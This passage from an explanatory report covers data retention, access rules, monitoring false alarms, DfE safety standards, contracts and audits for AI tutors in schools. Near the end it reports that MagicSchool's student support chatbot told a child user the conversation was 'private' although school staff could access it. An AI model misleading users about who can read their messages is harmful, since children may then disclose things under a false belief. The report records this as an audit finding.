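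The school can also suspend its own deletion schedule with a legal hold. Google and Microsoft both let administrators place a hold on a student's chats, and neither company permanently deletes the chats while it lasts. The school has to lift the hold when the dispute is over, or the 30-day rule stays suspended for that student.

A company's collapse can be just as disruptive. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

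In early December, Character.ai announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This exclusion depends on the company knowing how old its users are, so the chats of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could still be transferred.

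School products also have clauses that cover a sale of the company. CodeAI says a new owner would have to handle the data under the same conditions. MagicSchool's notice explicitly covers bankruptcy as well. It requires a buyer to honour the existing privacy commitments until the buyer has notified schools of material changes and given them a chance to exercise their rights. But MagicSchool may take up to 30 days after a sale takes effect to tell schools about it.

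Under the invented school's schedule, every transcript in the live database on the day of such a sale would be due for deletion by the time the notice arrived, and the last backup copies would expire 35 days later. With six-year retention, the buyer would still have nearly all the transcripts. The contract should require the tutor provider to delete the school's data before any transfer unless the school agrees in writing to move it.

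## Deciding who may read a student's chats

Someone can read a transcript until the school deletes it. With 30-day retention, the invented school has about 12,900 transcripts in the live database during term. A maths teacher, a worried father, an engineer at the tutor provider and a police officer could each have a good reason to want one. They usually need to know something specific, such as whether the student is safe or why the tutor stopped working, and the school can often tell them without showing them the conversation.

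### What each reader needs

The table shows access rules that the invented school could adopt.

| Reader | What they need to know | What they normally see | When they may read the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | What she did and what the tutor told her | Her own chats and learner profile | Any time until deletion |
| Teacher | Which topics to teach again, and who needs help | Skill estimates, time spent, how often a student asks for answers | The student shares it, or a senior colleague approves a stated reason |
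| Safeguarding lead | Whether a student is in danger | An alert with her name and the flagged exchange | The excerpt isn't enough to decide what to do |
| Parent | How their child is getting on, and whether she is safe | A progress report, and a call from the school if there is a serious concern | The student agrees, or the law gives the parent a right to it |
| Tutor provider's staff | Why something went wrong | The error and the session code | The school approves access to one session for a limited time |
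| Model provider's reviewers | Whether someone is misusing the model | Nothing, under a zero-retention agreement | The provider's own software flags the session |
| Police and courts | Evidence about a particular event | Nothing | An emergency, or a valid legal demand |

The student should also see everything the dashboard shows her teacher about her, because she is the person most likely to notice a mistake. If she uses a shared family computer, the tutor should require her to sign in again before it opens an old chat.

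A teacher wouldn't have time to read all the chats even with permission. If students use all three of their weekly sessions for maths, a class of 30 produces 90 sessions a week, which would take seven and a half hours to read at five minutes each. A list showing that 14 students dropped the minus sign when factorising is more useful for planning the next lesson. The dashboard should build such lists from fixed categories instead of machine-written summaries. If a teacher suspects that a student got the tutor to do her homework, asking her to solve a similar problem is a faster way to find out than reading her chats.

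The safeguarding lead needs to see what the student wrote, because a label such as "violence, medium risk" wouldn't show whether "I could kill my brother" was a joke about a broken phone charger. The flagged message and two exchanges on either side would usually be enough. In a session of 25 turns, that is a fifth of the conversation. At least one deputy needs the same access to cover illness and holidays.

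Engineers at the tutor provider can reproduce most faults with an invented conversation instead of a student's real one. Some companies that sell monitoring software to schools employ people to check alerts before passing them on. This saves the safeguarding lead time, but strangers then read some of the most private things students write. Before signing a contract, a school should find out whether its provider does this.

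The school has the least control over the model provider's reviewers. They may read a flagged session under the provider's own rules, and the school will probably never see a record of it. They can't help the student, because they don't know who she is. The school can best protect her by not sending them her name or account number.

A police officer who asks for a student's chats should put the request in writing, name the legal power and specify the sessions. If a life is at risk, the school should immediately share what the police need and do the paperwork afterwards. It should not send automatic alerts to the police. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that police in Tennessee had arrested a 13-year-old girl after monitoring software flagged an offensive joke she had made in a school chat.

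### Recording who looked

Each time someone opens a chat, the software should record who opened it, when and why, which session it was, and whether they saw an excerpt or the whole text. The entry shouldn't quote the chat, or the access log would become another copy of it. People who read chats must not be able to edit the log, and somebody who doesn't read them, such as the school's data protection officer, should check a sample every month.

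The log also has to cover searches and downloads. A staff member who searches all 12,900 transcripts for "pregnant" has in effect looked through every one, even if she opens only two. The log should also record when IT staff look up a name in the gateway's table.

Students should be able to see who has opened their chats. Seeing that nobody has opened them all year gives a student a better reason to trust the tutor than a privacy notice could. The school may need to delay showing students this information while it looks into a safety concern, for example if a parent could see the student's screen.

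### What England expects a tutor to record

In England, the government has set out much of what an AI tutor should record and report. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) contains product safety standards for AI tools in schools and colleges. This guidance, written mainly for suppliers, replaced a shorter set of "expectations" from January 2025. The January 2026 update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, as Davies notes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*.

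The new sections greatly increased the amount of monitoring. Under the standards, a tutor for students should:

- record the student's prompts and the tutor's responses;
- alert staff when a student looks for harmful content or says something that suggests a safeguarding issue;
- report how long each student uses it;
- report how often students ask it to do their thinking for them, and how often it does so;
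- report each student's level of "personal and emotional engagement", without directly disclosing what she wrote;
- look for signs of distress, including negative emotional language, sudden increases in requests for help and spikes in use at night;
- notify the safeguarding lead of worrying patterns, such as repeated personal disclosures or reluctance to end a session.

The school must enter the safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, and the supplier must confirm them before the product goes live. High-risk alerts then have to reach that person "within an agreed timescale". The standards don't specify the timescale, so the school has to negotiate it. The school must also decide how to handle alerts late at night, when the safeguarding lead is probably asleep. The tutor should give the student a helpline number straight away and should not suggest that someone at school is reading.

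The standards also limit what the tutor keeps. A product may store what a student types only if it is directly relevant to supporting her learning or required for monitoring. It should not otherwise store or reproduce personal information. The supplier should keep the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, use it only for those purposes and let only authorised staff see it. Commercial uses, including training models, need a confirmed lawful basis. To use a student's own work commercially, the supplier also needs a parent's permission, because the student owns the copyright and is under 18.

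The tutor also shouldn't encourage personal conversations. The Department for Education expects a tutor's prompts to stay on the learning task and not to draw out disclosures about feelings or family. Starting a session by asking how a student's mother is would break this rule, even if the question was meant kindly.

### Whether one tutor can do both

The two sets of demands conflict less than they seem to, because the system can store a transcript for monitoring without using it in a later prompt. The memory rule easily allows a learner profile of skill estimates, but not automatic memory that saves whatever the model selects as notable.

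However, two of the more private designs are hard to reconcile with the standards. A tutor that stores the conversation only in the browser tab keeps no lasting record of prompts and responses. A fully anonymous tutor can't report how long each student uses it, or detect that the same student has mentioned feeling hopeless in four sessions. Someone has to be able to link a student's sessions, but the school can do that through its gateway, so the tutor provider doesn't have to.

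The design that comes closest to meeting both sets of demands builds on the school gateway, which already gives each session a new code, adds the student's name to safety alerts and keeps the learner profile at the school. It needs three additions:

1. When the session ends, the software reduces it to a short record: minutes spent, skills practised, requests for full answers, answers given, and whether the amount of personal content was low, medium or high.
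2. The gateway adds this record to the student's figures at the school. If several sessions in a fortnight score "high", it notifies the safeguarding lead.
3. The tutor provider encrypts the transcript so that only the school can unlock it, and deletes it after 30 days.

Step 3 relies on public-key encryption, in which one key locks a file and a different key unlocks it. The tutor provider has the locking key and the school has the unlocking key. The provider's software handles the text while the student is typing, but once the session closes, the provider's staff can't read the stored transcript without the school's help. A thief who copied the provider's database couldn't read the transcripts either.

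The engagement report is the hardest part to reconcile with privacy. A label such as "family illness" discloses what a student has been writing about, so the report should give only a level of engagement. But even that can reveal a lot. If a student's level jumps from low to high in the week her mother goes into hospital, a form tutor who knows the family can guess the subject. The school could reduce this risk by showing teachers one level per half-term and giving weekly levels only to the safeguarding lead. The standards call for regular reports to teachers but don't specify how often.

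This arrangement still leaves the school with a record of how emotionally each of its 1,000 students talks to the tutor. Schools didn't need such a record when students did their homework from textbooks. The department wants it because a student could become dependent on the tutor, which is a reasonable worry about a product that is always available and always responds patiently. But the standards set no retention period for the figures and leave the supplier and the school to define "minimum". The invented school could delete them with its other usage figures after 30 days, which is long enough to spot a pattern over a fortnight.

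Suppliers may still be far from doing any of this. When the standards came out, Davies suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet them, partly because developers build the tools on general models tuned to please the user and answer quickly.

### How many alerts would be false

Suppose that 6 of the invented school's 3,000 weekly sessions contain a real safeguarding concern, and that the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions. It would then flag about 65 sessions a week, about 60 of them wrongly. These figures are invented, but they show how false alarms can outnumber real concerns when software looks for something rare.

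True alerts: 6 × 0.90 = 5.4 a week

False alerts: 2,994 × 0.02 ≈ 60 a week

The safeguarding lead would receive about 65 alerts a week, and only one in twelve would point to a real concern. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take almost 11 hours a week. The filter would still miss about 23 real concerns over a 38-week year.

If each ordinary session has a 2% chance of a false alert, the chance that a student gets through 114 sessions without one is 0.98¹¹⁴, or about 10%, so about nine students in ten would have at least one during the year. In practice, fewer students would be affected because the alerts would cluster among those who, for example, are studying *Macbeth* or write in dark jokes. But some of these students would repeatedly come to the safeguarding lead's attention for no good reason.

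Setting the filter to flag fewer chats reduces false alarms but misses more children. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.5% and the share of real concerns caught fell to 70%, the safeguarding lead would receive about 19 alerts a week, but the filter would miss 68 real concerns a year instead of 23.

A second check can do better. Suppose a slower, more thorough program examines only the 65 flagged sessions, dismisses 80% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones. The safeguarding lead would receive about 17 alerts a week, of which 5 would be real, and the two programs together would miss about 33 concerns a year. This works only if the two programs make different mistakes. If both mistake quotations from *Macbeth* for threats, for example, the second will not remove those false alerts.

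The standards also describe "tiered" responses to distress, which can reduce the load. These range from pointing the student to a support page to notifying the safeguarding lead. "I hate maths, I'm so stupid" contains negative emotional language, which is on the department's list of signs, but the tutor can respond with encouragement and suggest talking to a teacher. No adult needs to be alerted. Messages about suicide, self-harm, abuse or grooming should always go to a person.

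School staff can't check these rates by reading the supplier's brochure, so the safeguarding lead should type a set of made-up messages into the tutor after every major update and see which ones produce an alert. Schools in England should already review their filtering and monitoring at least once a year, according to *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), but a language model can change several times in a year.

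### Monitoring and honest questions

The argument for monitoring is that a student may tell the tutor something she has told no adult, perhaps because software seemed easier to talk to than a person. If the tutor only gives her a phone number, her safety depends on her calling it. On the figures above, monitoring would bring roughly 205 real concerns a year to someone who could act on them, and a school that turned it off would learn of them only by chance. Some dangers also become apparent only over several sessions, such as when a student mentions an older friend in one and secret presents in another.

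Safeguarding specialists make a similar argument about school technology in general. In a November 2026 statement, *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, Powell argued that blocking harmful pages can't deal with grooming or worrying changes in a student's behaviour, and that schools also need monitoring that can identify these. Schools in England have had a statutory duty to provide appropriate filtering and monitoring since 2016, so the invented school couldn't choose to do neither.

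However, there is little evidence that monitoring protects children. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND looked at software that checks for suicide risk. School staff described students the software had helped to identify, but the report found little research on how accurate it was or whether it left students better off. No known trial has compared schools that use the software with schools that don't.

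False alarms are much better documented. The Associated Press found that Gaggle, a widely used monitoring product, had sent more than 1,200 alerts to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of those came from homework. That is a smaller share of false alarms than in the invented example, probably in part because Gaggle's staff screen alerts first.

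Monitoring also creates new records that can leak. In 2025, the Associated Press and The Seattle Times reported that the school district in Vancouver, Washington, had released almost 3,500 sensitive student documents to reporters without removing names. The district's monitoring software had flagged the documents, some of which concerned depression and suicidal thoughts.

Monitoring can also affect students who are never flagged. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, nearly six in ten students agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts online because of monitoring, and eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for. These answers don't show what students actually stopped doing, and the group opposes much of this software. But a tutor depends on students admitting what they don't understand. A student who thinks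 her teacher will read the chat may avoid asking a basic question about fractions or a biology question about contraception.

Monitoring can also defeat its own purpose by deterring students from raising concerns. Suppose half of the students with a serious concern stop mentioning it to the school's tutor and use a chatbot on their phones instead. The filter would then catch 2.7 concerns a week instead of 5.4, and the students who switched would be talking to a product that can't contact anyone at their school. So even someone who only wants to catch as many concerns as possible should care about privacy.

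English students have had some say in the standards. In *Generative AI in Education*, Davies describes discussions held in November and December 2025 with more than 1,000 students, from Year 6 to Year 13, in 23 schools and other settings. The students wanted evidence that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them. They expected the government to provide that assurance, but also wanted a part in the decisions. Some asked for a "schools mode", and the standards now say that a tutor shouldn't give full answers by default.

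Davies calls the discussions "a powerful mandate" for the new standards. They support the call for safe tools, but a student can want a tool to be safe without wanting her teacher to receive a report on how emotional she has been. The participants also weren't a random sample of students, and Davies's organisation, Connected by Data, campaigns for this kind of public involvement.

On balance, the school should let software check every message for a short list of serious dangers, but let people read very little. This keeps most of the benefit of monitoring, because a person still sees the exchanges that suggest a child is at risk. The school can also explain this to students simply and truthfully: "A computer checks your messages for signs that you or someone else is in danger. If it finds any, the safeguarding lead will read that part of your chat. Your teachers can't open your chats unless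 you share them or a senior member of staff agrees to a written reason."

### When a student wants to keep a chat from a parent

Suppose a 15-year-old working on an essay types, "Dad's been drinking every night since Mum got ill. Please don't tell him I said that." The tutor should not agree to keep it secret, because it can't keep that promise and because the English standards rule out language that suggests secrecy. It can tell the student that this sounds hard, suggest an adult they could talk to and explain that someone at school may see the message.

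At an English school, the filter would probably flag the message, and the safeguarding lead would read the excerpt. She should normally speak to the student before contacting anyone at home. If she thinks the father puts the student at risk, she can refer the case to the local authority's children's services without telling him first. If the student is coping and has an aunt nearby, a conversation and a note in the file may be enough.

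Her father might then ask the school for her chats. The right to a copy belongs to her, and at 15 she will usually understand it well enough to decide for herself. The school should therefore ask her, and can normally refuse him if she objects. But what she wrote is also information about him, so he could ask for it as his own personal data. The school could still withhold it to protect her, because the law doesn't require it to give one person their data if that would harm someone else. Parents of pupils at schools maintained by a local authority also have a separate right to see their child's educational record, which can include information the pupil supplied. That right has exceptions for serious harm and doesn't apply to academies, which now make up most English secondary schools. A maintained school should get legal advice on whether chats would count as part of the educational record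 before it stores any.

An American public school has much less freedom to refuse. If the transcript is an education record, her father has a right under FERPA to see it, even if she asks the school to keep it from him. Once he has asked, the school can't delete it to avoid showing him. School staff must still report suspected abuse or neglect to the authorities, even without his permission.

An English school is expected to record the chat but can usually keep it from the student's father. An American school has no general federal duty to record the chat, but may have to hand over any record it keeps. It should therefore store transcripts only if state law or its own safety policy requires them. It could run the filter on messages during the session, keep only the excerpts that lead to action and delete the rest when the session closes.

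Many secrets involve no danger. If the same student wrote that she thought she was gay and hadn't told her parents, an English school would have no reason to tell them, and the filter should have no category for it. Nobody would read the message, and the school would delete it with the rest of the transcript after 30 days. An American school that stored the message might have to show it to a parent who asked, which is another reason for American schools not to keep transcripts.

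### The consultation on certification

The English standards may soon matter more. On 10 November 2026, the Department for Education opened a consultation on a certification scheme for educational technology. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department plans to run the scheme itself, and that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. Certification would focus on whether a product meets safety requirements.

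The DfE's edtech safety standards cover products including AI tutoring tools, platforms for students with special educational needs and the systems schools use to manage their records, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

The department has also sought help explaining what the standards mean in practice. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited children, teachers and developers to submit pictures of imaginary products between 14 September and 16 October. Each had to show a product that met a standard, one that failed it, or an "edge case" that raised a real question about how to interpret it. The organisers planned to publish a selection online in November to help people respond to the consultation.

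Schools and developers responding to the consultation could usefully raise the edge case of a tutor that records every chat but lets almost nobody read it. They could ask the department how long a supplier must keep prompts and responses, whether an encrypted log that only the school can open is enough, and whether a report of "low, medium or high" satisfies the rule on emotional engagement. Without answers, a cautious supplier will probably keep full transcripts for years to be sure of complying, and a cautious school will let more staff read them than it needs to.

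## How schools and regulators assess a tutor's data handling

England has no certification scheme for AI tutors yet, so each school must judge products itself. Data protection law requires an impact assessment, which is mostly a written exercise. The law doesn't require schools to test the product, but testing can uncover things missing from the paperwork.

### The impact assessment, step by step

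The school, as controller, is responsible for the assessment. Warwickshire County Council explains in an advice note that the school is legally required to at least describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce them. A school can do this in seven steps.

1. Describe the data flows. List every record the tutor creates, who sends it to whom, where each company stores it and when it deletes it. The invented school's retention schedule has twelve records, so its description needs at least twelve lines.
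2. Test necessity. For each record, ask what would stop working without it and whether something less revealing would do. A school year can often replace a date of birth, and a username can replace a full name.
3. List the risks to students. These are harms such as embarrassment, unfair treatment or a missed call for help. Fines and bad publicity are risks to the school and belong elsewhere. Give each risk a likelihood and a severity.
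4. Choose measures. Each one needs a named person, a deadline and a way to check that it works. Then score the risk again.
5. Consult students, and change the plan if they find a problem.
6. Decide. The head teacher, advised by the data protection officer, approves the tutor, approves it with conditions or rejects it. If a high risk remains after all the measures, the school must consult the regulator before going ahead.
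7. Set a review date. A year is reasonable, but the school should look again sooner if the provider changes the model, adds a feature such as memory or brings in a new subcontractor.

Under the Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* (2025), guidance from the Irish regulator, a school has to finish the assessment before it starts processing data. Even a trial with one class counts as processing. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, says the school must also keep a record of its checks on the supplier and how it reached its decision, so that it can show the regulator it took reasonable steps.

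Most schools start their AI assessments from scratch, using general guidance that doesn't cover AI and children's data, according to Browne Jacobson's *Schools white paper on AI and data*. The law firm wants the government to publish standard templates. The Irish regulator already offers schools a general template, and in November 2026 the Department for Education updated its advice on when to consider an assessment before sharing data. A template saves a school from having to write the headings, but the school still has to find out how its own tutor handles data.

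Consulting students is the step schools will be most tempted to skip. The GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which makes it easy to justify not asking. Consultation is also easy to do badly. *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025) describes a workshop with young people aged 14 to 21, whose first thoughts about AI in education were homework and being accused of cheating. They found it hard to recognise AI that was built into school systems where they couldn't see it. A school that asks students whether they like the tutor will therefore learn very little about their views on less visible data handling, such as error logs.

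The invented school could instead show 15 students the path of one message, ask them to mark every copy that surprises them, and then ask what they would stop typing if a teacher could read their messages. The national discussions that Davies described can't replace this, because those students weren't looking at this school's tutor. If the school goes ahead with something students objected to, it should write down why.

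### One risk, filled in

Suppose that one session in a hundred contains a remark about illness in the family. At the invented school, that would be 30 sessions a week. The assessment could deal with one of the resulting risks like this:

| Part of the entry | What the school writes |
|---|---|
| Risk | A machine-written summary on the teacher's dashboard reveals that a student's mother is ill |
| People it could harm | The student and her mother |
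| Likelihood without measures | High: about 30 sessions a week may contain such a remark |
| Severity | Medium: she may be embarrassed, or stop asking the tutor for help |
| Measures | Turn off session summaries; build the dashboard from a fixed list of skills |
| Person responsible, and deadline | Head of IT, before the first student logs in |
| Check | Type the remark into a test student's account, then look for it as her teacher |
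| Likelihood with measures | Low: an update could turn summaries back on |
| Decision | Accept, and repeat the check after every major update |
| Review date | 1 June 2027 |

Many schools would list "data breach" as a risk and "the provider complies with the GDPR" as the measure against it. Nobody could check that entry, and it wouldn't lead anyone to change a setting.

### Contract terms that matter

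A school in the EU or the UK must have a written contract with any company that processes personal data for it. The Data Protection Commission's *Third-party service providers and GDPR considerations* (2025) lists what the contract has to define, including the purpose and duration of the processing, the types of data and the categories of people the data is about. A provider can fill in all of these headings with phrases that allow almost anything. The invented school could ask for more precise wording:

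| Term | Too vague | Precise enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | "To provide and improve our services" | To answer students' messages, report skill results and send safety alerts, and nothing else |
| Retention | "As long as necessary" | Transcripts for 30 days after the session and backups for 35 days; the school may shorten either |
| Subcontractors | "Trusted partners" | A list of names and what each receives, with 30 days' notice of any change and a right to object |
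| Training | "We may use de-identified data to develop AI" | Neither the provider nor any subcontractor trains or tests models on the school's data, even with names removed |
| End of contract | "Delete or anonymise" | Return whatever the school asks for, delete the rest within 30 days and confirm this in writing |

If a provider insists on using chats for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use, and an ordinary processing agreement won't cover it. According to *Procuring digital learning tools*, a guide from the Dutch law firm ICTRecht, the two sides typically sign a separate data-sharing agreement, and the Dutch regulator has urged schools to settle such uses clearly when they buy. For a tutor used by 15-year-olds, it is simpler for the school to refuse that use.

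Schools may have to bargain over retention periods. Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* reports that most of the 28 British education companies the ICO audited applied the same fixed periods to every school. Some companies promised to delete data at the end of the period but instead anonymised it and kept it for themselves. In one case, the "anonymised" information could still be linked to an identifiable person, so the word "anonymise" shouldn't appear in a deletion clause.

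The auditors also found subcontractors whose terms let them keep children's information to train AI. Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that some of the companies that had hired them learned this only during the audit. So a tutor provider may promise in good faith that nobody trains AI on student chats and still be wrong. The school should ask for a copy of the model provider's terms and evidence of the account settings that apply.

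The contract should also require the provider to report every personal data breach to the school without undue delay. This is already a legal duty, but Leiu notes that companies often thought it covered only serious breaches. The contract should also ban significant changes to the terms unless the provider first informs schools, children and parents and gives them a chance to stop the processing, as a Council of Europe report recommends. With an AI tutor, the change might be a new memory feature that the provider switches on for everybody.

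The Department for Education's *Third party suppliers* lists security questions for schools to ask about matters such as staff vetting and tested backups. It also tells schools to make sure nobody can access the information from outside the UK. Taken literally, this would rule out any tutor whose model provider runs its servers abroad. Data protection law allows transfers abroad with safeguards, so a school that accepts such a transfer should record its reasons in the impact assessment.

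Finally, the contract should permit the school to test the product. The Austrian school in the Microsoft case had to answer for data flows that neither it nor its ministry understood, and a few hours with a test account might have prompted the right questions earlier.

### Setting up the test accounts

A school technician can run the four checks below without seeing the provider's code. She needs test accounts for two students, a teacher and each of the other roles, all attached to a made-up class. She should type only invented information, and the safeguarding lead should know about the test in case it triggers an alert.

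She should create the accounts exactly as real students get theirs, because default settings can depend on how and where an account was opened. Atabey and colleagues give the example of a child who opened an account with Grammarly, a writing assistant, in Türkiye and then moved to the UK. By default, Grammarly would keep using the child's data for commercial purposes unless the child found the setting and turned it off.

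### Check 1: plant a fact and look for it later

During Monday's session on factorising, the technician mentions that her tortoise is called Quibberford. On Tuesday, she opens a new session and asks for a word problem about a pet. If the name Quibberford appears in it, the product has persistent memory. If not, she asks what her tortoise is called. She saves this direct question for second because it gives the software something specific to search for. She also makes both requests from the other test student's account, where the name should never appear.

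It helps if an assessor tells the tutor several kinds of facts, such as a weak topic, a hobby and an illness in the family. A tutor that keeps only a learner profile should return to the weak topic in a later conversation but not mention the hobby or the illness. If a personal fact does come up again, the assessor can repeat the test on a different computer. If the fact appears there too, the provider or the school is storing it on a server. If it appears only in the original browser, it is probably stored on the device.

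A single appearance of Quibberford in a new session shows that the product saved the fact, but its absence is weak evidence that the product didn't, because a product may save the fact and use it only occasionally. If a product used the fact in a share p of new sessions, the chance of not seeing it in n sessions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 26%, that chance is about 5% for ten sessions, so ten sessions without the fact rule out, with 95% confidence, only products that use it in more than about a quarter of sessions. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 sessions without the fact.

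Even 59 clean sessions would say nothing about whether the provider keeps the transcript.

### Check 2: watch which addresses the page contacts

Every major browser has developer tools with a "network" panel that lists each request a page makes. The technician opens the panel, signs in as a student, sends a message and signs out. She then sorts the addresses into those belonging to the tutor provider, the school's login service and everyone else, and checks the last group against the subcontractors in the contract. She should do this once without touching the cookie banner and once after refusing all optional cookies. She can open individual requests and often see whether they contain the student's message or account number.

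Atabey and colleagues used Ghostery, a browser tool that labels the tracking companies on a page, to examine MagicSchool, an American AI platform for schools. In February 2025, they opened an account for a 12-year-old and followed a teacher's link to an assignment. They found trackers from Amazon, Google Ads and Intercom. Advertising and analytics cookies were on by default, contrary to MagicSchool's privacy policy.

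Their most widely publicised finding, that advertisers from adult websites were tracking the child, calls for more caution. They reached it by clicking on Intercom in Ghostery and following its connections to other companies. Those connections are a good reason to question MagicSchool, but on their own they don't establish that an adult website received anything about the child. The researchers say that tools like Ghostery give a limited view, and the privacy experts they consulted thought no tool could accurately show how companies process children's data.

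The browser's network panel can prove that the browser contacted a company, but not what the company did with the data or what the tutor provider's server passed on. The model provider normally doesn't appear in the panel, because the tutor provider's server, not the browser, contacts it. The check is also harder with a tablet app than with a web page. Atabey and colleagues had this difficulty with Mind's Eye, an app-only art tool for people with disabilities.

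### Check 3: delete a chat and ask for the data

A technician types a distinctive phrase into a new chat and asks for a copy of all the data on the account. This copy should contain the phrase. If it doesn't, the provider's copies are incomplete, and the phrase's absence from a later copy wouldn't show that the chat had been deleted. She then deletes the chat and asks for another copy.

The legal right of access belongs to real people, so a made-up student doesn't have it. A technician can instead use an account in her own name, or the school can request the data under its contract.

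If the phrase is still in the later copy, the deletion only hid the chat or missed another record, such as a memory note. The school's own retention settings, in Google Vault for example, could also have kept the phrase, so she should check them before blaming the provider. If the phrase is gone, the provider has removed it from the records it searched, but it may not have searched its error logs, its backups or the model provider's records.

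Some products may fail before this point. Turner reports that the ICO criticised companies for building systems from which they couldn't easily retrieve or erase information. A provider that takes three months to produce one test student's data won't meet the legal deadline for a real request.

### Check 4: sign in as each role

The technician types one harmless phrase and one that should trigger a safety alert into a test student's account. She then signs in as a classmate, the student's teacher, a teacher of another class, the safeguarding lead and the school's administrator, and as a parent if parents have accounts. In each role she looks through every screen, searches for the phrases and tries the download button, because the download may contain more than the screen shows. She also copies the web address of the student's chat and opens it while signed in as the classmate, because a badly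 built site may show the chat.

Afterwards, the access log should list everything she opened. If it doesn't, staff could read real chats without leaving a trace.

She should also ask the tutor who can read the conversation and compare its answer with what she saw. When Atabey and colleagues did this kind of walkthrough in February 2025, MagicSchool's student support chatbot told a child user that the conversation was "private", although the company's policies gave schools access. A student who believed that might type things they wouldn't show a teacher.

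This check gives firm evidence of what each role inside the school can see. It doesn't cover engineers at the tutor provider or reviewers at the model provider, who use separate systems. A clean result may also become outdated, because an update can suddenly change what a role can see.

### What the British regulator found

The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026), published on 24 June, reports on audits of 28 companies whose products are widely used in British schools. The companies took part voluntarily during 2024 and 2025. According to Mills & Reeve's *Edtech* (2026), auditors watched technical demonstrations, read documents such as contracts and impact assessments, and questioned the companies in person or in writing.

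The products included classroom apps, learning platforms, behaviour and safeguarding systems, and school record databases. The companies estimated that the audited safeguarding and data-sharing services covered more than 90% of UK schools. The auditors made 596 recommendations, about 21 per company, and the companies accepted 98%.

Leiu and Turner report these results:

| Problem | Share of the 28 companies |
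|---|---|
| Records of how they used data were incomplete | Almost 90% |
| Privacy information wasn't detailed enough | About 80% |
| Couldn't show how they had built children's privacy into the product | Nearly 80% |
| Documented or reported breaches incorrectly | Over 70% |
| Retention periods were unclear or unjustified | About 70% |
| Contracts lacked detail or required terms | About 70% |
| Were controllers for some uses without recognising it | Almost 70% |
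| Hadn't fully considered data minimisation | Almost 50% |
| Hadn't properly checked their subcontractors | About 50% |
| Had carried out no impact assessment | Over 40% |

With 28 companies, each one accounts for about 3.6 percentage points, so "about 70%" means roughly 20 of them.

Several of the other problems arose because companies didn't recognise when they were controllers. They saw themselves as processors, which was usually right for their main service. But many also used children's data to develop products, analyse performance or train AI features, and one had sold anonymised pupil profiles to education researchers. Because they didn't see themselves as controllers for these uses, they often had no lawful basis for them, hadn't told families and hadn't assessed the risks. About 70% couldn't show that schools or children had authorised these uses.

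The retention figure counts both companies that never clearly set a retention period and companies that kept data longer than they could justify. A few kept it indefinitely, in some cases because a planned deletion never happened. A school could easily miss a failed deletion, because the written policy would look fine.

On data minimisation, Turner reports that classroom learning apps were especially likely to collect data they didn't need. Some gathered pupils' ethnicity, health conditions and eligibility for free school meals, and some made those fields compulsory.

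The auditors found good practice too, particularly in security. One company banned all internal reuse of personal data and tested its products with synthetic records. Others let schools choose what data to collect and how long to keep it, so a school can realistically ask a tutor provider for these controls.

### How far those findings apply to AI tutors

The audits did not cover generative AI assistants, so none of these percentages describes AI tutors. Some of the audited products did have AI features, and 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology* notes that several of these lacked adequate safeguards, particularly where they relied on another company's AI system. Most AI tutors also rely on another company's system.

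The ICO said it had received no evidence of actual harm to children, which is a reason to treat the more alarming headlines with caution. But the auditors were examining how companies handled data, and a family could rarely trace a harm to a company if it didn't know the company had used the data.

It is hard to know whether the rest of the market is better or worse than the 28 audited companies. Mills & Reeve describe them as a representative sample, but a company that expected to do badly could have declined to take part. The audits also predate the 2025 Act's new duties towards children, and the companies have since agreed to make changes. According to Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*, the regulator is working with 12 of the 28 for up to a year to make sure those changes happen.

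### Audits of AI tools used in schools

The child-rights audit by Atabey and colleagues examined five generative AI tools: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye. MagicSchool comes closest to an AI tutor, since its student tools include a tutoring bot. The researchers used the products through child accounts and compared what happened with the companies' policies and marketing. They tested between December 2024 and February 2025, and again in August 2025.

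An audit of five classroom AI apps found that none complied with UK data protection rules, according to *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), a press release from Digital Futures for Children, the research centre behind the audit. Grammarly's pages contacted advertising services even on education accounts, where the company had promised not to allow this. Copilot also activated advertising trackers when a child used it.

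The audit covered safety as well as privacy. When a researcher posing as a British child mentioned suicidal thoughts, MagicSchool's chatbot gave American helpline numbers and provided British ones only after the researcher corrected it. It did not alert teachers. Grammarly's chatbot handled a similar message well, giving British emergency numbers and suggesting the child talk to a trusted adult. A school could run the same test on its own tutor in ten minutes.

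The three researchers later compared the same tools with the 15 standards of the UK's Children's code. MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design* reports their provisional finding that no tool fully met the standards. For 22 of the 75 combinations of tool and standard, there wasn't enough public information to reach a judgement. The researchers couldn't assess the company's impact assessments for four of the five tools, since outsiders can observe how a product behaves but can't make the company show them documents.

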